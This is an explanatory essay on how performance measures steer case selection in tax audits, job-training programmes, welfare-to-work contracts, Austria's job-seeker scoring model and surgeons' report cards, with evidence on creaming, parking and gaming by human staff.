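# How performance measures steer the selection of cases, and how audits detect the shift

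## How a performance measure comes to choose the cases

Public agencies usually have more cases than they can handle. A tax authority receives more returns than its auditors can check, a benefit office cannot investigate every claim, and a city with a few hundred subsidised flats may have thousands of applicants. Agencies choose among these cases with a selection system, which can be caseworkers, written rules, a trained model or, most often, some mixture of them. They judge this system, and the staff who run it, by a performance measure, a number such as the share of audits that find an error.

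When a performance measure is easier to raise than the result it stands for, an agency tends to select more easy cases, meaning those that raise the measure with little effort, whatever they contribute to the agency's real goal. This can happen without dishonesty. Reported results improve, while the people or the money the agency most wanted to reach may get less attention than before.

### Ranking with a limited capacity

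Most selection systems are essentially a ranked list with a cutoff. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes how this works for services such as housing for homeless people. An agency sorts people into categories, ranks the categories, and hands out a fixed number of places from the top until none remain. If a category has more people than there are places left, each person in it has an equal chance of getting one. Suppose there are 500 places, with 300 people in the top category and 400 in the next. All 300 get a place, the 400 each have a 50% chance of getting one of the remaining 200, and everyone further down has no chance. If every category holds one person, the scheme is an ordinary ranking of individuals.

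When an agency uses a trained model, it usually ranks cases by a risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a long review of automated decision systems, describes the common form, in which the agency acts on everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the budget often determines the threshold. An inspector who works through a pile of files from the most suspicious to the least does the same thing without a computer.

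An agency can find more of the cases it seeks by ranking cases more accurately or by lowering the cutoff for screening, and more accurate ranking isn't always the better choice. According to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), extra screening capacity has a large effect when capacity is small, and better prediction matters most when existing predictions are poor.

One measure of how well a list works is its hit rate, the share of selected cases in which staff record what they were looking for. Machine-learning researchers call this precision. Tax officials often watch its complement, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end without any change to the return. A second measure is the number of missed cases, which are those that contain the thing but that nobody selected. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tax returns contain an error and an office can examine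 500. If it finds 300 errors, its hit rate is 60%, compared with the 10% that picking at random would give, and it has missed 700. A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a life-threatening condition. The model produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients but failed to identify 67% of those who had sepsis.

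A real tax office would know about the 300 errors but not about the 700. This problem is called selective labels: outcomes are known only for the cases that someone selected. It affects both training and evaluating a model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the training problem in symbols. X is what the agency knows about a person, Y = 1 is the outcome it is looking for, and D = 1 is a past decision to select. The agency wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for anyone with those characteristics. A model trained on past cases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people with those characteristics whom someone had already judged worth selecting.

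Bail is the standard example. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that courts observe rearrest or failure to appear only among defendants whom judges released. Medical statisticians knew the problem decades earlier as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper on patients who never receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare, policing and financial auditing among the affected fields. If an agency trains next year's model on this year's findings, the gap can sustain itself through a feedback loop, in which past selections supply the data that guide later ones. Statistical methods can partly correct this, but they need either a random check sample (cases chosen by chance, regardless of score) or assumptions about how past staff chose cases.

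### Three places where a proxy enters

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies enter a selection system through the label a model learns, the measure developers use to compare models, and the target managers set for staff. Different people usually make these three choices, often years apart, and none of them has to be thinking about easy cases.

The target label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The outcome an agency cares about, such as serious tax evasion, is rarely recorded in a database, so developers commonly take a recorded outcome and treat it as the real one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes this approach as brittle because the results depend heavily on the choice of proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of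 an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People who live far from work then score badly even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Liu and colleagues hesitate to attribute such choices to naivety. Institutions collect most of their data for administration, and developers build labels from what the institution has. Organisational politics also affects the choice. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study by Passi and Barocas in which choosing the target involved judgment and negotiation.

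Suppose the label is "the audit led to a change in the return". A correction of $50 and a correction of $50,000 carry the same label. A model trained on it will rank returns by the chance of any correction, so returns with common small errors that a single document can prove will tend to rank highest, although nobody asked for this. If earlier auditors examined a return with sophisticated evasion but couldn't prove it, the training data records that return as clean, and the model ranks similar returns even lower.

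For services, how someone is likely to fare also differs from how much the service would change that. Liu and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the service and Y(1) for the outcome with it. A model of baseline risk ranks people by the expected value of Y(0), but an agency seeking the largest total benefit should rank them by the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Liu and colleagues accept that helping the neediest first is a defensible aim, so they don't treat risk-based ranking as simply wrong, but they want agencies to state which aim they are pursuing. The distinction matters for easy cases because a person who would have done well anyway has a good recorded outcome but gains almost nothing from the service.

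Of the proxies, the measure used to compare models gets the least public attention. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, appeared in 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT. At CHIL the most common measure was AUC-ROC, which appeared in 78.8% of such papers. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A weakness of the survey is that a language model read the papers and the researchers checked only a handful by hand. They found its reports of accuracy and AUC-ROC good, but its reports of precision were sometimes a judgment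 call. Moderate error would not close the wide gap between the popular measures and the rest.

Accuracy is a poor guide for rare outcomes. In the example of 10,000 returns, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. Accuracy also treats a needless examination and a missed case as equally bad, which Flores and colleagues show is a special case of a more general cost formula. They mainly object that researchers pick measures that don't match the decision at hand, and they recommend alternatives that average over a plausible range of costs. But their cost model still assigns the same loss to every missed case, and the common measures likewise count cases one by one. None of these measures accounts for one case being worth forty times another, or taking ten times as long. A developer who uses such a measure to pick the best model may be picking the one that is best at finding small, frequent,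 recognisable cases.

Targets for staff also influence which cases are chosen. Even with a sensible label and a well-chosen model, people decide which file on the list to open first and when to give up on a difficult one. If a manager asks for a certain number of closed cases a month, staff have a reason to favour cases that close quickly. Staff can also disregard a model. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending the programme with the highest estimated benefit, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Improving the model therefore doesn't by itself fix a bad target.

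### A thousand staff hours

A hypothetical office shows how widely the measures can differ. It has 1,000 staff hours and plenty of both simple and hard cases. A simple case takes 2 hours, succeeds 90% of the time and recovers $1,000 per success. A hard case takes 20 hours, succeeds 50% of the time and recovers $40,000 per success.

| | Simple cases only | Half the hours on each | Hard cases only |
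|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 500 | 275 | 50 |
| Expected successes | 450 | 237.5 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| Money recovered | $450,000 | $725,000 | $1,000,000 |

The simple cases have a higher hit rate than the hard ones, 90% against 50%, and produce 18 times as many successes. The hard cases bring in more money, averaging $1,000 per hour of work against $450 for the simple ones. The simple cases in this office are easy because they are short and nearly always succeed.

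All three proxies favor simple cases over hard ones. A model trained on whether cases succeed will correctly rank every simple case above every hard one, because simple cases have a 90% chance of success and hard ones have 50%. A developer who compares two models by the hit rate among their top-ranked cases will prefer the one that better separates simple cases from hard ones. A caseworker with a monthly quota of successes can replace one hard case with ten simple ones in the same 20 hours, which raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 9. The office loses an expected $11,000 on that swap, because it gives up $20,000 to gain $9,000.

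The middle column shows that moving half of all the hours to hard cases lowers the hit rate only from 90% to 86%. The drop is small because the hit rate counts every case equally, however many hours it takes, and only 25 of the 275 cases are hard. A manager who watches the hit rate would barely notice whether the office spends half its time on hard cases or easy ones.

Selection drift is a change over time in the kinds of case selected that a change in the population does not explain. For example, suppose a tax office begins by splitting its hours evenly between simple and hard cases, and after three years works only on simple ones. Its hit rate has risen from 86% to 90% and its successes have nearly doubled, but the money it recovers has fallen by 38%. The shift might be a reasonable response if simple errors had become much more common among taxpayers or the hard cases had run out. Identifying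 drift therefore requires a comparison with the population, which the office's figures for hits and successes do not provide.

Money isn't the real goal either. Taxpayers don't always end up paying what an auditor assesses, and if an office pursued only $40,000 cases, everyone else would learn that small cheating is safe. Simple cases could be the right choice if the example made them worth $3,000 each or counted their effect on other taxpayers. The example shows only that the measures can give results that differ by large factors for the same thousand hours, so choosing a measure amounts to choosing cases.

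### Goodhart, Campbell, and the economics of several tasks

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers rely on it for control. In a recollection reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line. He had been struck that relationships between economic quantities broke down most severely for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets.

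Goodhart's law is narrower than its popular versions. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine but depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A survey of tax offices might well find that offices with high hit rates also recover more money, because good auditors pick good cases. Once head office starts to reward the hit rate, some offices will raise it by switching to simple cases, and the old correlation will no longer be useful to head office. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that the name now covers several distinct failures, so citing the law does not by itself explain what went wrong.

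Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, wrote directly about public administration. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), he argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was Soviet factories, which made their heaviest product, such as the largest nails, when planners measured output by weight, and their smallest when planners counted items. He took his evidence seriously but acknowledged that it was mostly anecdotal.

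Neither statement says why honest, hard-working staff would shift their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied a mechanism. In their model an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) who divides attention among several tasks. The worker's attention benefits the employer, costs the worker something, and produces signals of performance, some precise and some noisy. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus rate on each signal. The best contract is the one that maximises

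benefit to the employer − cost to the worker − ½ × r × variance of the worker's pay,

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The employer can't choose the worker's attention directly. The worker chooses it, by maximising bonus income minus personal cost.

When the burden of work depends only on the total attention a worker gives, and not on how it is divided among tasks, a higher bonus on one task draws attention away from the others. If the employer cannot measure an important task, it cannot reward that task directly and can only keep attention on it by weakening the bonus on the measurable task that competes with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance pay, even though a good measure of one task exists and workers respond strongly to it. This result assumes that workers put in some effort without a bonus, which seems plausible for most public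 servants. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be on any other task that competes with it for the worker's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's lead example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams cover. In the model both can be right, since total effort may rise while its division among tasks gets worse. The model also yields a remedy other than weaker bonuses, which is to give one worker the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another worker the rest with weak ones. The office with a thousand hours could give simple cases to a team with a quota and hard cases to a team without one, so that no individual has to choose between the two kinds.

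### The case for simple measures

It is still reasonable to track the hit rate and the count of closed cases. The office can calculate both at little cost from its own records as soon as the cases close. By contrast, the money finally collected may not be known until appeals are finished, and the effect on other taxpayers' behaviour may never be known precisely.

Simple measures also make staff answerable to outsiders. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), people typically see what an agency produces but not the effort, compromises and omissions behind it. A count that legislators or journalists can follow from year to year is one of the few checks they have. If an agency answers every bad number by saying that its real work can't be measured, outsiders have little means of finding out whether it is telling the truth or covering for idleness.

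The strongest argument concerns the people whom an agency examines for nothing. Flores and colleagues give a short proof for an office with a fixed number of cases to select, K. Let P be the number of cases in the whole population that contain the thing sought, and TP the number of these that the office selects. Then K − TP people undergo a needless examination and P − TP cases go unfound. Give a needless examination the cost c and a missed case the cost 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1, and the total is

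c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP.

TP is the only term on the right that can change, so the office can lower the total only by raising TP, whatever the value of c. Because K is fixed, this is the same as raising the hit rate. Each time the office replaces an empty case with a real one, it both spares an innocent person an audit and finds a guilty one. An office in this position therefore does not need to decide how much a needless audit matters compared with a missed fraud.

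The proof requires that every case count equally and that K be fixed. The thousand-hour office meets neither condition, because its capacity is measured in hours and the number of cases it can examine depends on which kind it picks. Suppose every unsuccessful case involves an innocent person. If the office works only on simple cases, with a 90% hit rate, it examines 50 innocent people for 2 hours each. If it works only on hard cases, with a 50% hit rate, it examines 25 innocent people for 20 hours each. The higher hit rate therefore comes with twice as many needless examinations, but they take a fifth as many hours in total.

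## Job-training programmes and employment services

Unlike a tax audit, a place on a training course is usually a benefit, so the people whom staff pass over tend to lose out. Researchers call it creaming when staff choose the people most likely to produce a good recorded result, and parking when staff accept harder cases but give them little or no service. Most of the evidence comes from programmes in which people, rather than trained models, selected the participants.

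### The Job Training Partnership Act

The best-studied example is the US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 600 local centres offered classroom training, subsidised on-the-job training and job-search help to people on welfare or with low family incomes. The Act directed centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" these opportunities. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that benefit and need are different, so the Act's two criteria could conflict.

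The federal government judged centres by the share of participants who had a job when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and by the average wage of those who had found work. States decided how to reward these results. A successful centre could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget. Staff couldn't receive this money as personal bonuses, but the centre could spend it more flexibly than its ordinary funds.

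These measures record how people fare after the programme, not how much it helped them. Suppose a recently laid-off clerk has an 80% chance of finding work alone and an 85% chance with training, while a man who has been out of work for years has a 20% chance alone and a 45% chance with training. Training the clerk adds an expected 0.85 placements to the centre's count but raises the clerk's chance of finding work by only 5 percentage points. Training the man adds an expected 0.45 placements but raises his chance by 25 points. The clerk is the easy case here because most of the recorded success would have happened without training.

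Heckman and colleagues show that even a centre that cares only about its trainees' earnings gains may have a reason to cream. Winning the bonus this year lets it do more for next year's trainees, which may outweigh the harm of choosing the wrong people now. In their model, this incentive arises in years when the centre has no bonus to spend. The scheme can also reduce total earnings gains across all centres if the bonus is large but few centres can reach the target, because those that miss it will have diverted effort towards it without receiving the bonus.

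### What the randomised study found

Measuring what training adds requires knowing what similar people would have earned without it. The National JTPA Study estimated this at 16 of the centres by randomly assigning accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. Interviewers asked about jobs and earnings about 18 months after assignment and asked a smaller sample again at about 30 months.

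An experiment of this kind can estimate average gains but not any one person's gain, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. They estimated the average gain in each subgroup, adjusting for the roughly 40% of people in the treatment group who never took part. Then they checked whether the subgroups that did best on the official performance measures also gained the most.

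They ran 32 of these comparisons, covering four performance measures, gains in earnings and in employment, two follow-up periods, and men and women separately. The relationship was negative in 20 of them. Only one of the 32 was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was negative, with smaller employment gains over 18 months in subgroups of women who had higher wages on leaving. No measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in gains between subgroups. The most encouraging result was for men's employment 13 weeks after leaving. A subgroup with 10 percentage points more men in work at that point tended to gain about $1,900 more per man over 30 months, though this fell just short of significance.

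Heckman and colleagues conclude that the short-term measures were essentially uncorrelated with long-term gains. But their estimates of those gains are noisy, which could make a useful measure look weak. The conclusion is more convincing because five other studies they reviewed, mostly of other programmes, gave negative or mixed results. The most favourable of the five covered a single course that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Training can also lead people to seek more education, which keeps them out of work for a while but raises their earnings later, so a short-term measure might even be negatively correlated with long-term gains.

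The same experiment suggests that creaming reduced the programme's total benefit fairly little. If everyone gained the same amount from training, the total would not depend on whom a centre enrolled. To see how gains varied, Heckman and colleagues compared each percentile of earnings in the treatment group with the same percentile among the controls. This assumes that a person's rank would be the same with or without training. For women, the gain over 18 months was zero up to the 20th percentile, where both groups earned nothing. It was positive and roughly constant from there to the 90th percentile, and then rose. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles, a centre that favoured women in the upper part of the range over those in the middle would have changed the total benefit very little.

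They also compared gains across characteristics that staff could see when people applied. AFDC, which appears in the table, was then the main cash welfare programme for poor families with children.

| Group at random assignment | Estimated earnings gain over 18 months | Estimated earnings gain over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Women receiving AFDC | $925 | $3,624 |
| Women not receiving AFDC | $712 | −$947 |
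| Men with a job | $2,839 | $6,328 |
| Unemployed men | $719 | $3,022 |
| Men outside the labour force | −$2,194 | −$2,726 |

Women on welfare usually had worse job prospects, so creaming would have excluded some of the women who gained most. Among men, those who already had a job seem to have gained most, so creaming would have raised the total gain. But only the 30-month difference between the women and the 18-month difference among the men were statistically significant. Across all the characteristics they tried, Heckman and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 32 tests. They infer that the efficiency gains and losses from creaming were modest and that objections to it must rest on fairness, but they admit that their samples were too small to rule out substantial losses.

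Their finding also implies that a centre could have concentrated on harder cases without reducing the total much. Women in the bottom fifth may be an exception, since the experiment found no earnings gain for them.

### Whom the staff accepted

Creaming is hard to identify because staff don't control most of the selection process. People have to hear about a programme and apply before staff can reject them. In Tennessee, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond estimated that the share of participants placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. That gap may reflect who applied as well as whom staff accepted.

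Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, separated participation into eligibility, awareness, application and acceptance, and enrolment. They found that eligibility rules explained much of the difference in participation between groups, and awareness explained more of it. People with fewer than ten years of schooling, for instance, were often unaware that the programme existed.

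Staff had the most influence at the last step, when they enrolled applicants they had already accepted. An earlier version of Heckman and Smith's work found that applicants who were black, lacked a high-school education, came from poorer families or had not worked recently were less likely to be enrolled. This fits creaming, since the official measures counted only people who had formally enrolled. It might also reflect applicants' choices, because some lose interest or find a job while they wait for a course. Heckman and Smith therefore call their evidence suggestive.

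*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996), the most direct study of staff decisions, found the opposite of creaming. It covered everyone who applied over two years to a single centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, and examined how the chance of acceptance varied with applicants' predicted earnings in the 18 months after assignment and their predicted long-term gain from training. Caseworkers preferred the applicants with the lowest expected earnings and showed only a weak tendency to accept those expected to gain most.

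If these caseworkers were typical, the performance measures may have been a useful check on staff who would otherwise have accepted people mainly because they were needy. But the centre was one of more than 600, and others were quite different. Heinrich found that managers in Cook County, Illinois, passed the pressure on to the organisations that ran the courses. They wrote placement targets into contracts and set them well above those their own centre faced. When they awarded new contracts, they gave the most weight to how a contractor had performed against its earlier targets for cost per placement.

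The JTPA measures therefore appear to have led staff to cream in some centres but not in others. Kind caseworkers seem to have resisted the incentive in Corpus Christi, while the enrolment data from other centres are consistent with at least some creaming.

### Choosing the date on which people leave

A centre could also improve its results without changing whom it trained. The employment measure counted people when the centre recorded them as leaving, so staff had a reason to choose that date carefully.

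A centre can improve its results by changing when it records leavers, without helping anyone find a job. For example, a centre might earn a bonus if at least 60% of its leavers are in work. At the end of the year, it has 100 people ready to leave, of whom 57 have jobs. If it records everyone, it misses the target. If it keeps 10 of the jobless people on its books until the next year, its rate is 57 out of 90, or 63%, and it earns the bonus. A centre with 70 of its 100 leavers in work can record another 16 jobless people this year and still meet the target, which keeps them out of next year's count.

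*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines whether this kind of strategic reporting was only a matter of bookkeeping or also diverted staff time and other resources from useful work. Courty and Marschke found that it harmed the programme's true goal. This problem differs from creaming, because a centre can choose its trainees well and still waste effort on timing their exits.

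Gaming is difficult to observe directly, so Courty and Marschke proposed an indirect test in *A General Test of Gaming*. They estimated how closely a measure tracked the organisation's true goal before and after the measure was rewarded. If staff start to game the measure, the correlation should fall. Their data from a public organisation fitted this prediction, and the method is close to a direct test of Goodhart's law. A fall could have other causes, but it is a useful warning sign for an agency that has good records from before it introduced a target.

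JTPA's targets also changed over time. According to the 2011 book *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues), which shares its title with the 2002 study, political pressure to show continuous improvement gave local managers a reason to perform worse at first so that they could improve later. The pressure also encouraged them to select trainees with good prospects and to limit the more intensive training.

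### Adjusting the target for harder clients

An obvious remedy for creaming is to set a lower target for a centre that takes clients who are harder to place, much as hospital regulators adjust surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were. From the start of JTPA, the federal government supplied a regression formula that predicted results from the characteristics of participants and the local economy, and states could use it to set each centre's target. If the formula predicted a lower placement rate for high-school dropouts, a centre that enrolled more of them got a lower target, so it had less reason to turn them away.

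The adjustment can alter whom staff choose. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke studied changes in the incentive to enrol people from particular groups. Caseworkers responded by enrolling more people from groups that had become more favourable to the centre's results. The extra people from those groups were weaker performers, as one would expect if staff had already taken the strongest. Courty and colleagues conclude that such incentives reduce creaming between groups but leave room for it within each group.

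Any formula can adjust only for recorded characteristics. A caseworker who interviews two dropouts of the same age may see that one is far more likely to find work. If the formula gives both the same weight, the centre scores better by taking the stronger candidate. A more detailed formula captures more of these differences, but it is harder for staff to understand and gives them more entries to manipulate.

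### The British Work Programme

Britain relied on the same idea when it launched the Work Programme for the long-term unemployed in 2011. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) describes the programme's design. The government divided the country into 18 areas, each with two or three main contractors, most of them private companies. The public employment office assigned people to these contractors at random, so contractors couldn't choose their clients, but the government left the methods almost entirely to them, so they could decide how much to do for each person. Creaming here means giving more attention to promising clients, and parking becomes the larger worry.

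Contractors received a small fee for each new client until April 2014. The main payment came once a client had been in work for three or six months, depending on the payment group. Further payments followed every four weeks for up to two years if the client stayed in work. There were nine payment groups, with higher payments for those the government considered harder to help. The government expected this to give contractors a strong reason to help everyone.

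A person's payment group depended on the type of benefit they claimed. Chris Grayling, then the employment minister, told a parliamentary committee that the government had wanted something simple to administer that left no room for argument. He accepted that people within a group would differ but thought the average gave contractors a sensible basis to work with. His reasoning has some force, since a contractor can't easily dispute or manipulate which benefit a client receives.

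The first phase of the government's evaluation found that contractors seemed to be "engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2013), in *Support for all in the UK Work Programme?*, reached a similar conclusion from published performance data and interviews with contractors, and judged that both practices were widespread.

In earlier research quoted by Carter and Whitworth, a subcontractor's employee said that some contractors sorted clients by colour. Green clients came in once or twice a week and had an expected date for starting work. Amber clients had some activity at least once a fortnight, and red clients might get a telephone call once a month. The employee said that "people are not using the word parking because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening". The official evaluation also found that contractors used their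 own profiling instead of the government's nine groups, which suggests that they didn't think benefit type was a good predictor of how hard a person would be to place.

The type of organisation seems to have mattered less than how the government paid it. Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of work programme research suggests*, a news report on work by Rees, Taylor and Damm, says that many contractors saw these practices as a rational response to payment by results. The researchers argued that the funding model, rather than an organisation's motives, determined behaviour. If they are right, replacing companies with charities under the same contract would not have solved the problem.

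Interviews can show that parking happened, but not how many more clients would have found work without it. Carter and Whitworth note that any kind of contractor may be unable to do much about a client's poor health or a lack of suitable local jobs. Some of the clients who received a monthly phone call might not have found work even with generous help.

### How much people differed within a payment group

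Carter and Whitworth tested whether the payment groups captured real differences in people's chances of finding work. They had no access to the programme's records, so they looked for people who resembled the programme's clients in Understanding Society, a large household survey. They could reconstruct four of the nine groups, covering about 90% of referrals. They found 933 such people and could follow 528 of them for roughly a year. Of these 528, 18% entered work that lasted long enough to trigger the main payment.

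Knowing a person's payment group was virtually no help in predicting whether they would find lasting work. Carter and Whitworth then fitted a statistical model to individual characteristics and divided the sample into tenths by predicted chance of lasting work. About 37% of people in the top tenth found such work, compared with fewer than 2% in the bottom tenth. Almost all of the variation in predicted chances was within payment groups, so the government would often have offered the same payment for two people with very different prospects. If that payment were £1,000, a contractor could expect about £370 from a typical client in the top tenth and less than £20 from one in the bottom tenth.

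Each part had only about 50 people, and Carter and Whitworth ranked the same people they had used to fit the model, which tends to make a model look better than it is. Even with individual characteristics included, the model's overall explanatory power was low. The gap between 37% and 2% might shrink in a new sample, but it would have to shrink a great deal before the payment groups looked adequate.

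A client's chance of finding work doesn't show how much a contractor would gain by helping. The contractor is paid even for a client who would have found work alone, so extra help for that client earns it nothing. A contractor that sought only profit would spend money where it most raised the chance of a payment, which might mean neglecting some of the strongest clients as well as the weakest. The survey therefore shows that the prices were badly matched to people's prospects, but not exactly whom contractors had reason to neglect.

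Carter and Whitworth propose new payment groups based on clients' predicted chances of finding work. Contractors would receive low payments for the 30% of clients with the best prospects, medium payments for the next 30%, and high payments for the remaining 40%. They prefer groups to an individual price for each client because any prediction will contain errors. They also argue that the groups would give taxpayers better value, since the government was probably overpaying for many of the jobs that clients did find. Australia already used a statistical profile to place job seekers in four streams with different payments, and rated contractors on results adjusted for their clients and local areas. It still had to reform its system repeatedly in response to parking, people placed in the wrong stream, and gaming by contractors.

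Dutch evidence suggests that the harm from creaming may again be smaller than its frequency implies. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied contracts that gradually moved from partial to full payment by results, comparing changes over time across the contracts. They found creaming and other gaming, but these had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results appeared to increase job placements among the more employable workers without making their jobs last longer, so it would have looked like a clear success if only placements had been counted.

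### The Austrian model

In Britain and the Netherlands, contractors decided for themselves which clients deserved effort. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) planned to do this openly with a statistical model. Synthesis Forschung, the Vienna research firm that built the model, published a description of it in 2018. The model estimated each job seeker's short-term chance of having at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and their long-term chance of having at least 180 days within two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% went into a high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% into a low group, and everyone else into a middle group.

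The model's inputs included age, sex, education, citizenship, health limitations, occupation, work history, the local labour market and previous contact with the AMS. It also counted care duties, but only for women. In the published example, being a woman and having care duties each lowered the predicted chance. The AMS reported that the model classified about four in five people correctly, or slightly more.

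The AMS intended to concentrate its expensive training on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work without much help, and planned cheaper counselling and support for the low group. Its management argued that a limited budget should go where it would do the most good, that the model reflected existing disadvantages in the labour market without causing them, and that caseworkers could change the classification.

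The model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit most from training, so its accuracy alone does not justify this plan. The JTPA experiment only partly supports favouring the middle group. It found no earnings gain for women in the bottom fifth, but women well above the middle gained about as much as those in the middle. Those results come from another country and an earlier period, so Austria would have needed its own experiment to know whether the middle group gained most.

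The AMS planned to introduce the model nationwide in January 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside that ruling and sent the case back to the lower court, leaving the model's legality unsettled. An important issue was whether the scores would in practice largely determine caseworkers' decisions, because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

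## Surgeons' report cards and a patient score that predicted cost

American health care has well-documented cases of selection by both people and machines. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of individual heart surgeons. This gave surgeons, who could still decide which patients to operate on, a reason to turn away those who might damage their record. In the 2010s many hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find people in need, but the score's developers had trained it to predict spending.

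### How the states adjusted death rates

In heart-bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from another part of the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. In December 1990 New York published the death rate among bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Supporters of these report cards hoped that patients would choose better surgeons and that weaker surgeons would improve.

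Raw death rates make surgeons who treat the sickest patients look bad, so both states also adjusted the rates for risk. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded characteristics, and the average of these chances is the surgeon's expected death rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula for the published figure:

risk-adjusted death rate = (observed death rate ÷ expected death rate) × statewide death rate.

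If the statewide rate is 3% and a surgeon's patients die twice as often as expected, the published rate is 6%.

Surgeons often have information about a patient that the model lacks. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) note in *Is More Information Better?* that a database may correctly record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe or complicated it is. Suppose a surgeon sees 200 patients, all with a predicted risk of 4%, and can tell that half of them really have a risk of 2% and the other half 6%. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 8 deaths, the number the model predicts, and a published risk-adjusted rate of 3%. If she operates only on the healthier half, she can expect 2 deaths where the model predicts 4, and her published rate falls to 1.5% even though she is no more skilled. She therefore gains by choosing patients who are healthier than their records suggest. Job-training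 centres could cream in the same way when a formula adjusted their targets.

Dranove and colleagues give two other reasons to refuse sick patients, and both would remain even if the model included everything the surgeon knew. Good and weak surgeons probably differ most in their results with very sick patients, so a weak surgeon can look nearly as good as a strong one by operating mainly on healthy people. Chance also matters because surgeons have few deaths in a year. A surgeon who performs 100 operations with an expected death rate of 3% has a published rate of 5% if two more patients die than expected. One unlucky year near the bottom of the rankings may hurt a surgeon's reputation more than one lucky year helps it. If results vary more among sick patients, a cautious surgeon will avoid those patients.

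In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards, and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding surgeons for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York survey that asked surgeons about two patients at equal risk. One needed a bypass, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which the state did not publish results. Of the surgeons, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Because the risk was equal, the answers suggest that publication was the reason, although surgeons may not act as they say they would in a survey.

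### Whom surgeons operated on

To study actual decisions, Dranove and colleagues used 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. They measured how ill patients were by the spending on their hospital care in the year before admission, and checked this against the number of days the patients had spent in hospital. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

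Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, because a fall in illness among bypass patients could mean only that older people with heart disease had become healthier. Surgeons have little influence over who is in the heart attack group, since a heart attack is an emergency and patients usually stay at the hospital where they first arrive. Most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons time to refuse patients.

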